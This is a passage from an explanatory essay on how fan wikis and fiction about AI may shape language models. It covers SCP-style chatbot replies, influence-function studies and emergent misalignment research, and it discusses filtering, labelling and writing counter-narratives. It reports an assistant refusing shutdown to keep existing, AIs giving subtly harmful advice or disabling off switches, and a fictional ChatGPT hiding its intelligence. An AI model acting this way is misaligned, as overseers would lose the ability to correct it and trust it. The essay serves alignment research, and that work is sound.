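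This may be a reason to expect less from wikis. An encyclopedia entry usually reports what a character did and summarises the motive, but narrates little of the decision as it happens. Memory Alpha's readers learn that Data resigned, but they don't follow his thoughts as he decides to. However, wikis state outright feelings that a story would only hint at, and nobody has tested which approach affects a model more.

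The trained assistant apparently learns most from the characters it most resembles, whether or not they are AIs. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, helpful characters start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters talk about crows. The assistant picked up the bee habit much more than the crow habit. It also took on more habits from characters with ties to prestigious universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

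If so, Huck's AI companion on the raft was a poor model for an assistant, and an AI that handles a difficult user politely was a good one. On a wiki, the influential pages would be those about helpers, including human ones. A few such characters could be enough to affect an assistant's behavior. When 100 of 6,000 stories showed a friendly helper giving subtly harmful advice after an insult, the trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of its conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Unlike wiki text, these stories were produced by the assistant itself in reply to a user's request, which may have tied their characters to it more closely.

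Timing could also explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained on its stories after pretraining and followed them with only a small amount of chat training. Tice and colleagues mixed their stories into 50 billion tokens of other text. They did not try the stories in a final stage of training, which is where their article-like documents had changed base models most.

The difference in tests may matter most, because the articles closely matched the questions that Tice and colleagues asked. When OpenAI's researchers tried those documents on tests less like the original questions, documents about good AIs lost most of their advantage over documents about bad AIs. On tasks with tools, the two kinds made no consistent difference. So stories might do worse than articles only on questions like those the articles matched. Anthropic's stories reduced misbehaviour on tests they had not been written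 for, which is harder to achieve.

These explanations could all be true, and the published results aren't enough to rank them. A useful next experiment would be to add Anthropic's stories to the midtraining of small and large models, remove the narrated thoughts from half of the copies, and run both kinds of test on every model.

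## What deployed models show, and tracing outputs to their sources

The clearest public case of a worldbuilding wiki's style turning up in a chatbot's answers dates from July 2025. A technology investor posted screenshots of ChatGPT replies that read like SCP containment reports, and presented them as fact. According to one reply, a user's conversation with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, had set off a "sealed internal containment event" with the file designation RZ-43.112-KAPPA. Wilkins reports in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* that other people quickly pointed out the likeness to the SCP Wiki.

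### How a style draws a reply in the same style

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard's explanation was that a model trained on a lot of text in a distinctive style will reply in that style when given a similar prompt. He thought the investor had happened to use words and phrases typical of the SCP Wiki, that ChatGPT had answered in the same style, and that its answers had then prompted more of the same. Howard put the wiki at over 30 million words, about 30 times the length of the Harry Potter series.

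The comparison holds up fairly well. The seven Harry Potter novels have roughly 1.1 million words, so 30 million would be about 27 times as many. A downloadable copy of the wiki, sandsmark's *scp-wiki*, has about 20 million words. It was last updated in August 2020, according to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, so 30 million is plausible after five more years of writing. sandsmark recommends the download to anyone who wants the text for "training some version of GPT".

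Thirty million words is still very little training data: about 40 million tokens, or fewer than three in every million for a model trained on 15 trillion. Howard's explanation could still be right, because much of the wiki's vocabulary is rare elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in a million passages are SCP text and that a phrase like "containment log" is 10,000 times as common in them as in other writing. One such phrase raises the odds that a passage is SCP text from 3 in a million to 3 in 100, and a second, independent phrase raises them to 300 to 1. Post-training complicates this calculation by making an assistant's ordinary voice more likely, but a long conversation can contain dozens of these phrases.

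### What the transcripts can show

A case like this might show only that the model has learned the genre, or it might show that the model writes in the genre without being asked. It might also show that the model describes itself in the genre's terms, for example as a captive that its keepers have to manage. Only this last behavior would be evidence about the model's self-conception.

ChatGPT could clearly write in the genre. It is harder to tell whether it did so without being asked. The screenshots include some of the investor's prompts, but he also described months of earlier use, which could have set the style.

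A user called David RSD tried to re-create the effect, as Tangermann describes in *It Doesn’t Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users*. When he asked what was archived under RZ-43.112-KAPPA, ChatGPT first replied that it knew of no such archive. It said the name resembled military codes or names in fictional media, and suggested that it might come from an internet hoax or a "creepypasta", a horror story shared online. David RSD then pasted in several of the investor's posts and one of his prompts. A few messages later, ChatGPT wrote a containment log about a "Non-Institutional Semantic Actor", sealed under a law that doesn't appear to exist.

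The pasted posts triggered the style after the designation alone had failed to, even though the designation looks like something from the wiki. This supports Howard's explanation and counts against ChatGPT having a standing tendency to talk this way. When David RSD became sceptical, ChatGPT called the log a "generated hypothetical reconstruction" in keeping with worldbuilding and storytelling. That could mean the model had been treating the text as fiction all along, although a chatbot that readily agrees with its users might have said the same to any sceptical user.

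The replies do touch on what language models are. In Tangermann's test, ChatGPT described an entity named Mirrorthread that arises inside language models as a side effect of their output. But the log is weak evidence of a self-conception, because the name and much of the vocabulary came from the investor's posts, and the entity it describes is not the assistant writing the log.

### When models write SCP-style notes about themselves

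In an undated transcript, *AI SCP 3*, a user asks ChatGPT for a full SCP entry about "yourself". It declines, on the grounds that it is not sentient and so cannot qualify. When the user asks for an entry about "chatgpt" instead, it writes one immediately.

The first draft is mild. ChatGPT is classed as "Safe", the lowest of the main object classes, and shows no signs of sentience. When a researcher in the story asks what it is, it answers that it is simply a language model designed to assist researchers. But the draft also includes two details the user had not asked for: the staff must keep ChatGPT on a server with no outside connection, like SCP-079, and it has "self-protection mechanisms" that defeat attempts to modify its programming.

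Those two details are a small example of how a genre's conventions can add assumptions about AI to a text. An SCP report needs something dangerous or inexplicable to contain, so a model that writes one about itself has to invent a reason for its containment. The user later introduced the more alarming material by asking for an addendum in which the Foundation discovers that ChatGPT has been pretending to be less intelligent than it is. ChatGPT wrote the addendum and raised its own object class to "Euclid".

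Claude Opus 4 wrote something closer to a spontaneous statement when a user asked it to add an entry to a page of prophecies by janus, the writer who described language models as simulators. The entry begins by telling the reader three times not to open the file. It then warns that the words know someone is reading them, and says that anyone who wanted artificial general intelligence is now looking at it. A closing note says somebody found the text in a conference room at Anthropic, in handwriting that matched no employee's.

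The user who shared this entry thought that the SCP Wiki had partly inspired it. The guess is reasonable, given the dangerous document and the mock record of where it turned up. However, the entry has no item number or containment procedures, and forbidden texts such as Ishmael Reed's poem "Beware: Do Not Read This Poem" are older than the wiki. The prophecies already on the page had also set a tone. The same user argued that the models had invented at least half of the recurring images in such writing.

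In all of these examples, a user supplied the genre, the subject or both, and no model described itself as a contained object in answer to a plain question. Somebody also found each example striking enough to post, so they don't show how often such replies occur. A better test would be to ask several models "What are you?" thousands of times, in fresh conversations and many neutral wordings, and count the answers that mention captivity, containment or escape. Even a clear result would not show whether the idea came from the SCP Wiki, a film or news stories about AI safety.

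### Estimating which passages affect an answer

Researchers who have access to a model and its training data can try to work backwards from an answer. One way is to estimate what would change if the model had trained on one more copy of a given passage. Retraining it for every passage would be impossibly expensive, so they use an approximation from statistics called an influence function:

influence of passage z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

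Here θ is the model's parameters and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the passage. Training on the passage moves the parameters in the direction −∇L, which lowers that loss. The matrix H describes how the loss on the rest of the training data curves around the current parameters, so H⁻¹ shrinks movements that would badly damage the model's other predictions. The log-probability of the answer under study is f, and ∇f is the direction that raises it most. A passage gets a high score if training on it would make the answer more likely. A score of 1 means one extra copy would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

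*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made this calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the answers studied came from an early Anthropic assistant. A user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

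The researchers scanned at least 10 million passages for each answer. They describe the passages that most influenced the largest model's shutdown reply as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a lifelike way, often with some desire for self-preservation. The ten passages they publish are more varied.

| | Passage | Fiction about an artificial mind? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HAL talks to the crew who are about to leave him | Yes |
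| 2 | A man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake | No |
| 3 | Geometric shapes discuss creatures that live on a line | No |
| 4 | A critic attacks a US intelligence report on jihadists | No |
| 5 | A list of stock replies for a chatbot | No |
| 6 | Aliens decide whether humans may "continue existing" | No |
| 7 | A household AI refuses to unlock its owner's front door | Yes |
| 8 | A car dealer loses $40,000 on a truck | No |
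| 9 | Commenters question a machine that has arrived from space | Yes |
| 10 | A writer argues that nobody can be forced to donate bone marrow | No |

The first passage is from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*, where HAL is more cooperative than his reputation suggests. He continues the countdown, says he enjoys working with human beings and politely asks why the crew cannot stay. A crew member with a hand near the cutoff switch wonders whether HAL is lonely. The passage includes a departure, an AI's feelings and the words "I enjoy", which all fit the assistant's reply, but HAL doesn't refuse to be switched off.

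None of the ten passages is recognisably from a worldbuilding wiki. The ninth comes closest, since it is a comment thread in which several people improvise a story together, one of them speaking as the machine. The fifth is dull text for real chatbots, of the kind that might be expected to compete with science fiction. In many of its lines the chatbot denies having emotions, yet the passage still raised the probability of a reply that claims to enjoy life, so a passage can influence an answer without agreeing with it.

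Science fiction was less prominent for two other replies that Grosse and colleagues studied, one about making paperclips at any cost and one in which the assistant says its goal is to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For both, the top passages were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. One article, about a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee, had a score of 0.088 for the superintelligence reply. In theory, adding one more copy of the article to the training data would make that reply about 9% more likely. That seems a large effect for one article, and the researchers did not retrain the model to check it.

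Model size made a large difference. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages for the shutdown reply all shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. The largest model's top passages were more often related by theme. If larger models learn in this more abstract way, they could absorb the idea of a captive AI from a wiki and express it in words that no wiki page contains.

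Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-play probably comes from imitating examples and descriptions in the training data, though they found only weak evidence against more sophisticated planning. The influence was also spread over a great many passages, so it is unlikely that any one wiki, or even HAL, accounts for the refusal.

The scores warrant caution because they apply to the pretrained model, whereas the reply came from an assistant that Anthropic had trained further. The scan also covered only a fraction of the training data, so it probably missed passages that were more influential. Influence functions estimate small changes around a finished model and can miss larger reorganisations during training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings.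 One fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters does not reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Later work has had more success with small fine-tuning sets, where it is practical to check the estimates. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks training examples by how much they contribute to emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow from training on harmful answers about a narrow topic, and tests the ranking by retraining the model on filtered data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that such estimates can find the examples that raise misalignment and rank them by importance. Neither approach would be practical for every page in a pretraining collection.

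### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the simpler approach of looking for word sequences in a model's answer that also occur, word for word, in its training data. The search requires access to all of that data, so outsiders can use the method only on models whose developers publish their training data, which rules out ChatGPT and Claude. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that searching 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

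The tool is this fast because its makers sorted every possible starting point in the training data alphabetically beforehand, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest matching sequence. It then keeps the longest and rarest sequences, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each.

In one of their examples, a model wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched it to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model could have learned the phrase elsewhere, because Bilbo Baggins shouts it in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit* and fans have repeated it all over the web. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. A match with a wiki page about droids would have the same problem, because the wiki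 repeats the films and other sites repeat the wiki.

Small changes of wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code by renaming the variables and then searching for the original. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. The new names had broken long matches into short fragments that many documents shared. Changing "droid" to "android" throughout a wiki article would have much the same effect.

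An idea with no distinctive wording is even harder to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an open model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and about 1% in the decision itself. The decisions' low share must partly reflect how short they are. Even so, a search for matching words would reveal little about why the model decided as it did.

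OLMoTrace could still help with the July 2025 case. Someone could give the same prompts to one of the open models it covers and check whether SCP reports are among the matches. This would test whether the model's output repeats phrases from the wiki, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned anything from the wiki about what AIs are like.

### From bad behaviour back to fan pages

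Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have come closest to connecting fan-wiki text with misbehaviour, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text, such as sarcasm or requests to ignore the rules. The researchers looked for features that the harmful training had strengthened, then increased them one at a time in models without that training. Increasing only a feature for "evil" or "uncensored" personas made the largest model give misaligned answers 62% of the time.

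They then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top pages were mostly blogs and opinion pieces on political or morally loaded subjects, along with descriptions of fictional characters from fandom pages. Villains, domination and manipulation were recurring themes. The researchers don't say how common the fandom pages were, and the villains were not necessarily machines.

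One feature responded to descriptions of artificial intelligence and science-fiction scenarios, especially dystopias and the colonisation of space. Increasing it produced misaligned answers only 4% of the time, but reducing it in the model trained on bad medical advice lowered the rate from 35% to 4%. The harmful training may therefore have relied partly on science-fiction ideas about AI. But reducing several other features also reduced misalignment, and the comparison with randomly chosen features covered only attempts to cause misalignment, not to remove it.

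The harmful training had also weakened features linked to the assistant's identity. In one model, when the researchers strengthened a feature for claims about the assistant's role, the misalignment rate fell from 23% to under 2%. A model that represents itself more firmly as an assistant may be less likely to act like a villain.

A page that activates a feature did not necessarily teach it to the model. The researchers had no access to the models' real pretraining data, so they substituted pages from a public collection. They also tried training models on the pages that most strongly activated three of the features, pairing each page with a suitable question. This did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent.

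Vetter and colleagues got a different result when another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on 1,000 of these produced misalignment rates of up to about 11%, with few incoherent answers. Some of the misalignment came from the format, since machine-written answers based on random pages also had an effect. But in the largest model, the rate was 4% with random pages and 10% with the selected ones, so the subject matter contributed too.

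They suggest that the model may already have learned the villainous character in pretraining, and that the new answers only linked it to the assistant. If so, fandom pages could matter as one of many sources of characters, even if training an assistant directly on those pages has little effect. Testing this would require adding such pages to a model's pretraining data or removing them, which was beyond the researchers' computing budget.

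## Filtering, labelling and writing other stories

Developers who worry about wiki fiction can remove it from the training data, use it less often, label it, or add text about AIs that behave better. Nobody appears to have tested any of these on wiki pages, so the evidence comes from experiments on general writing about AI and on text that is harmful in other ways.

### Removing pages or whole wikis

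A filter's recall is the share of unwanted pages that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed pages that were unwanted. Suppose a *Star Trek* wiki has 10,000 pages, of which 100 are about artificial minds, and a keyword filter removes 600 pages, including 95 of those 100. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is 95 ÷ 600, or about 16%. One of the 505 pages removed by mistake might be a page about poker that briefly mentions an android player and, a few lines later, calls another player dangerous. A stricter matching rule would keep the poker page but also miss some pages about machines that want their freedom.

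Tice and colleagues chose high recall for their pretraining experiment and accepted the mistakes that came with it. They call their keyword method "likely unsuitable for production training runs". Among the documents it flagged were a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and an essay on kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. A developer who wanted models to know how people argue about the responsible use of AI would want to keep both.

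A trained classifier can take context into account, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used an existing classifier that rates web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). It treated documents rated 3 or higher as harmful, and these made up 5.5% of the text. A higher cut-off would usually improve precision but reduce recall.

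Removing a whole domain is simpler because nobody has to judge individual pages. But if 1% of Fandom's text is about artificial minds, as guessed earlier, 99% of the deleted text would be about something else. Removing the domain would also miss most fiction about AI, which is on other sites. The model would lose cultural knowledge too. It would still know who Darth Vader is, because many other sites mention him, but the fan wiki may be the only detailed source on a minor game or an old television series. An assistant that can search the web could look up some of this when a user asks.

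In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate, but by much less than adding good examples did. The best objection to removing such text is that it leaves a model ignorant. A commenter discussing the work considers a model that has never seen text about reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. It would probably cheat less often at first. But if it stumbled on a cheat during later training and was rewarded for it, the commenter expects it would become misaligned more easily and correct itself less, because it would lack the context to recognise what it was doing.

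The case for filtering is stronger for practical instructions than for stories. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that if training data leaves out discussions of security measures, a misaligned AI has to work out for itself how to get around them, and is more likely to make a mistake that people notice. This argument applies to a description of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, but not to an entry on whether droids feel sadness.

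### Using them less often

A developer can also keep the wikis but lower their weight, for instance by training the model on each page once instead of four times. This takes almost no extra work, because developers already choose how much weight to give each group of text. The page about poker stays in the data, and the model still learns most of what it would have learned about minor television series.

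Giving wikis less weight in the training data changes very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wikis supply 1% of all text about AIs, and that half of this text portrays AIs as dangerous, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 40.1% of all text about AIs portrays them as dangerous. Cutting the wikis to a tenth of their weight lowers this to 40.01%. A developer could reduce the weight of every dark portrayal on the web, but would first have to identify them, which is also the problem with filtering.

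Giving SCP reports less weight in training may also do little to stop a model from learning their format, since the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that a model could learn such a distinctive format from a few hundred examples.

### Labelling text during training

Conditional pretraining keeps the unwanted text but labels it. In an early test, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining to reduce offensive text, personal information and badly formatted computer code.

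1. An automatic scorer gives each sentence or line of code, x, a score R(x).
2. The training program puts a "good" marker in front of x if R(x) is at least some threshold t, and a "bad" marker if it is lower.
3. The model learns to predict the text as usual. Because the markers are part of the text, it learns one set of predictions for what follows "good" and another for what follows "bad".
4. When people use the model, the developer starts each reply with the "good" marker and sets the probability of the "bad" marker to zero, so the model cannot switch.

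Labelling gave the best balance between following the preferences and retaining general ability. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same preferences. However, a model trained this way may handle text without markers less well. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) suggests leaving some of the training text unmarked to reduce this problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, notes that researchers knew little about how the method scales to larger models or more complicated preferences.

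A preference about how an AI should behave is much more complicated than a rule about formatting code. A developer could quickly label all of Orion's Arm as fiction, but labelling the bad conduct in it means judging GAIA, who saved most of Earth's living things and then sent billions of people into exile. The review suggests using separate markers for different qualities, so a page could carry both labels.

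A fiction label alone would probably do less than a label for bad conduct. Models in Anthropic's tests learned from plainly fictional stories, and in experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a plain "is not" left looser associations in place. Transformer reports that a filter has to catch roughly 90% of the problem text to work. Labels for bad conduct may not need to cover as much, because a model that has learned from them what a "bad" story looks like could recognise others that nobody labelled.

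Minder and colleagues tested a more elaborate kind of label. They used the classifier to score 500 billion tokens of web text, then had a language model write comments on every document that counted as harmful and on an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared at a random point in about a tenth of all documents. They were written in the first person, as if the future assistant were reacting to what it had just read, and cited relevant articles from a constitution of values. A special marker preceded each comment, and the researchers used the same marker in post-training to introduce the assistant's replies.

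They then gave the finished models two-choice dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without comments. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining gave no such improvement, and neither did filtering out the harmful documents. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth as much text, the improvement was only about 2 points.

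The wording of the comments mattered. In a test of how well the smaller models followed the constitution, third-person comments barely improved on no comments. A neutral notice such as "this page is fiction" is closer to a third-person comment than a first-person one, which is another reason to expect little from it.

The comments added only about 0.55% to the training text, but a 35-billion-parameter model had to write about 51 million of them. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the sample conversations in post-training were written in the same style as the comments. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily.

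The main objection to labelling is that it teaches a model the bad behaviour and relies on the label to contain it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how such containment can fail. The researchers took models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained them further on harmless conversations. With more of this harmless training, the models gave fewer misaligned answers in standard tests. But when a system prompt mentioned coding, they still gave misaligned answers, even after the most harmless training. Those models were not trained with labels, so the comparison is loose, but a labelled model might similarly behave well in ordinary use and badly when a prompt looks like an SCP report.

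### Adding stories about better AIs

In the best-known attempt to supply counter-narratives, Scott Siskind awarded Aaron Silverbook a $5,000 grant to produce about 5,000 novels about well-behaved AIs. The idea first appeared in a blog post by Siskind and others at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. They were sceptical that dark stories make AIs dangerous, and ended by pointing out that if such stories did, a few thousand books about well-behaved AIs would solve the problem. "At the time, I thought I was joking," Siskind wrote in the grant announcement, which the blog post *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reproduces.

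Silverbook's project is called Hyperstition. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook estimated that a training set of a trillion words contains perhaps a billion words of fiction about AI, with 70% about AIs that misbehave and the other 300 million words about good ones. A language model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so doubling the amount of fiction about good AIs would take 3,000 novels and cost about $7,000. All these figures are guesses, and recent training sets are more than ten times as large, but even ten times the cost would be trivial for a big developer. Silverbook acknowledged that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed".

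The novels, which are meant to counterbalance the internet's fiction, retell existing stories with a helpful AI companion added. Silverbook gave the language models outlines because, as he explains in *Silicon Morality Plays*, they are bad at planning a long plot and stopping at the right point. For about 2,000 of the novels, the outlines were chatbot summaries of popular out-of-copyright works. The outlines for the other 3,000 came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries from Wikipedia, and each novel also had to include three random devices from TV Tropes, which is also a wiki.

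A second collection has 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in which angelic beings help people in settings such as Song Dynasty China and the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Even fiction about virtue tends to include some villains. *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's report on this collection, describes an unexpected difficulty with antagonists. A story about opposing racism or preventing the end of the world needs one, and the obvious choices were "a very racist guy and Doctor Apocalypse".

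When Tice and colleagues tested material from both collections, it had far less effect than their short, article-like documents. This made Silverbook more pessimistic about fiction. He suspected that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training, and suggested trying something as simple as a cartoon for toddlers. Anthropic got better results with its own stories, so his pessimism looks premature.

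The article-like documents were also cheap, at about $500 per billion tokens. Developers usually mix such text with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining data, as Baines and colleagues did. This doubles the amount of training, but the total is still small. The larger drawback may be the modest loss of general ability that Tice and colleagues measured.

A developer who adds millions of machine-written words also has to know what is in them. In 2026 Hyperstition ran a contest for fiction that a model had to write from a single prompt, with no editing. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a Hacker News discussion, the user networked quotes the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued that many of the stories were disguised allegories about chatbots. In "The Tallyman", for example, a creature that collects debts speaks like a clerk and cannot break its own rules, even when it seems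 to regret them. gwern read several such stories as arguments for giving AIs more autonomy, and reported that most of the judges had not noticed.

Other readers disagreed. One found no allegory in "The Tallyman", and another accepted that the creature stands for an AI but could not find the moral. A developer cannot settle this kind of question with a keyword search. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that harmful training data, much of it fiction, can pass safety screening.

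### What writers and hosts can do

A wiki's host can ask crawlers to stay away or limit how fast they download pages. Some crawlers ignore such requests, and older archives already contain the pages. An individual contributor usually has no say, because one robots.txt file covers the whole site. If the licence lets anyone republish the text, as the SCP Wiki's does, copies can also appear on sites that allow crawlers.

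Contributors can add a marker string to a page themselves. This is a long random sequence of characters, usually next to a note asking developers to exclude any document that contains it. People who write tests for AI systems use such strings to keep their questions out of training data. Developers can filter for the string easily and with almost no mistakes. They can also use it to check roughly whether a page was excluded, because a model that can complete the string from the first few characters has probably trained on a page that contained it. But no developer is obliged to look for the string, and anyone who copies the page to another site can leave it out.

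Writers could also invent different AIs. The rarest kind in the wiki sample was an AI that could resist human control but calmly accepts correction. Contributors to Orion's Arm or the SCP Wiki could write about one, but Memory Alpha's editors have to record what happens on screen. A 2,000-word entry would supply about two in every ten billion tokens of a large training set, so it would matter only if a developer deliberately repeated it. That developer could more easily generate thousands of similar entries, but couldn't publish them on the SCP Wiki, which bans machine-written text.

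Alex Turner, who proposed the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, wants developers to change how they train AI, not people to change what they discuss. He added a notice saying so to his essay after readers worried that people would use it to silence critics of AI. He wrote that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of other tokens. He thought public discussion would do some harm, however, if the effect turned out to be strong and developers did nothing about it.

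One commenter replied that people who write about misaligned AIs have a responsibility to keep that text away from crawlers as far as they can. Another could barely imagine how the writing could have been a mistake. This commenter argued that if ordinary human text is safe to train on, stories about bad AIs did no harm, and if it isn't, somebody has to write about the danger so that people know. The commenter thought the writing would be a mistake only if human text were safe apart from the stories about bad AIs, but in that case *2001: A Space Odyssey* would already have made it unsafe.

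Turner's argument is stronger for wikis. A developer can remove, label or outweigh a million pages with one decision, while a volunteer who gives up a story changes almost nothing. The shared-responsibility view is more convincing when applied to someone who publishes technical details for evading monitoring, because a single document could be useful to a model.

### Disputes about values

Someone has to decide what a good AI is like. Tice and colleagues rewarded AIs that defer to their developers, Minder and colleagues wrote comments from a constitution, and Silverbook borrowed principles from Anthropic. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes using the same method to make a model more compassionate towards animals, and a separate project has invited the public to submit stories for that purpose. Many people would welcome a kinder model, but livestock farmers might reasonably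 object that nobody consulted them. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad values could use such techniques too, and say that choosing the right values is beyond the scope of their work. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on how stories about AI shape AI, so very few people are making these choices in public.

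Flattering stories may also teach models things that aren't true. Silverbook worried about confusing models by telling them they are benevolent angels. One reader suggested keeping the angels but making the story an accurate metaphor, in which people summon the angel with a great circle of silicon. A more ordinary falsehood could do more harm. If a model learns from thousands of articles that AI systems always report their own mistakes, it may trust another AI's report when asked to check for errors. Documents about what a good AI should do, or what one particular AI did, are less likely to cause this problem than documents about what AIs are like in general.

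Whether a model needs to read about bad AIs to recognise one matters most for models that help with safety research. Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and a monitor that has never encountered the idea of a deceptive machine is not much use. Turner's hypothesis allows models to learn about deception, as long as they don't read large numbers of examples in which the deceiver is an AI. Adding examples in which an AI considers deception and rejects it addresses both concerns better than filtering does, because the model still learns what deception looks like.

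Finally, the wikis belong to people who write for pleasure and for one another. In *Machining Friction*, an entrant in Hyperstition's contest asks whether fiction about AI should be interesting or "healthy, optimized, and totally fine". The contest's stories don't settle the question. In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic's first impression was that they were not slop but "also not especially good". Orion's Arm has many kind AIs because its founder was tired of murderous ones, which is a good reason for a writer to choose a theme. Asking horror writers to make their monsters considerate for the benefit of a language model would spoil the SCP Wiki for its readers. It would also discourage stories that mainly criticize the people in charge, like those about the Foundation's conscripted AIs.

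### One entry under each option

The file on SCP-079, the hateful computer from 1978, shows how differently these options would work in practice.

A keyword filter like the one Tice and colleagues used would almost certainly remove the file, along with the nearly identical description on the video game's wiki. Removing the SCP Wiki's domain would delete the original and thousands of unrelated reports but leave the copy on the game's wiki. If the file were given a lower weight, the model would train on it less often but would still learn the format from other reports.

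A fiction label would not indicate whether an assistant should behave like SCP-079. A scorer looking for bad conduct would have to go through the file line by line. It would presumably mark the computer's insults as bad, but would also have to decide how to judge the researcher, who tells the computer that it is not in prison, only "in study". A comment in the style of Minder and colleagues could address both characters' behavior. It might read, "I would want an honest answer about why I was here, but I would not try to escape to get one."

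A marker string would keep the file out of future training sets if developers checked for it and copies of the file included it too. A counter-narrative would leave the file unchanged and add another story to the training data, perhaps about a captive computer that finds a working phone line and tells the guards. Rewriting SCP-079 to be content in captivity would remove most of the story, and older crawls would still contain the original.
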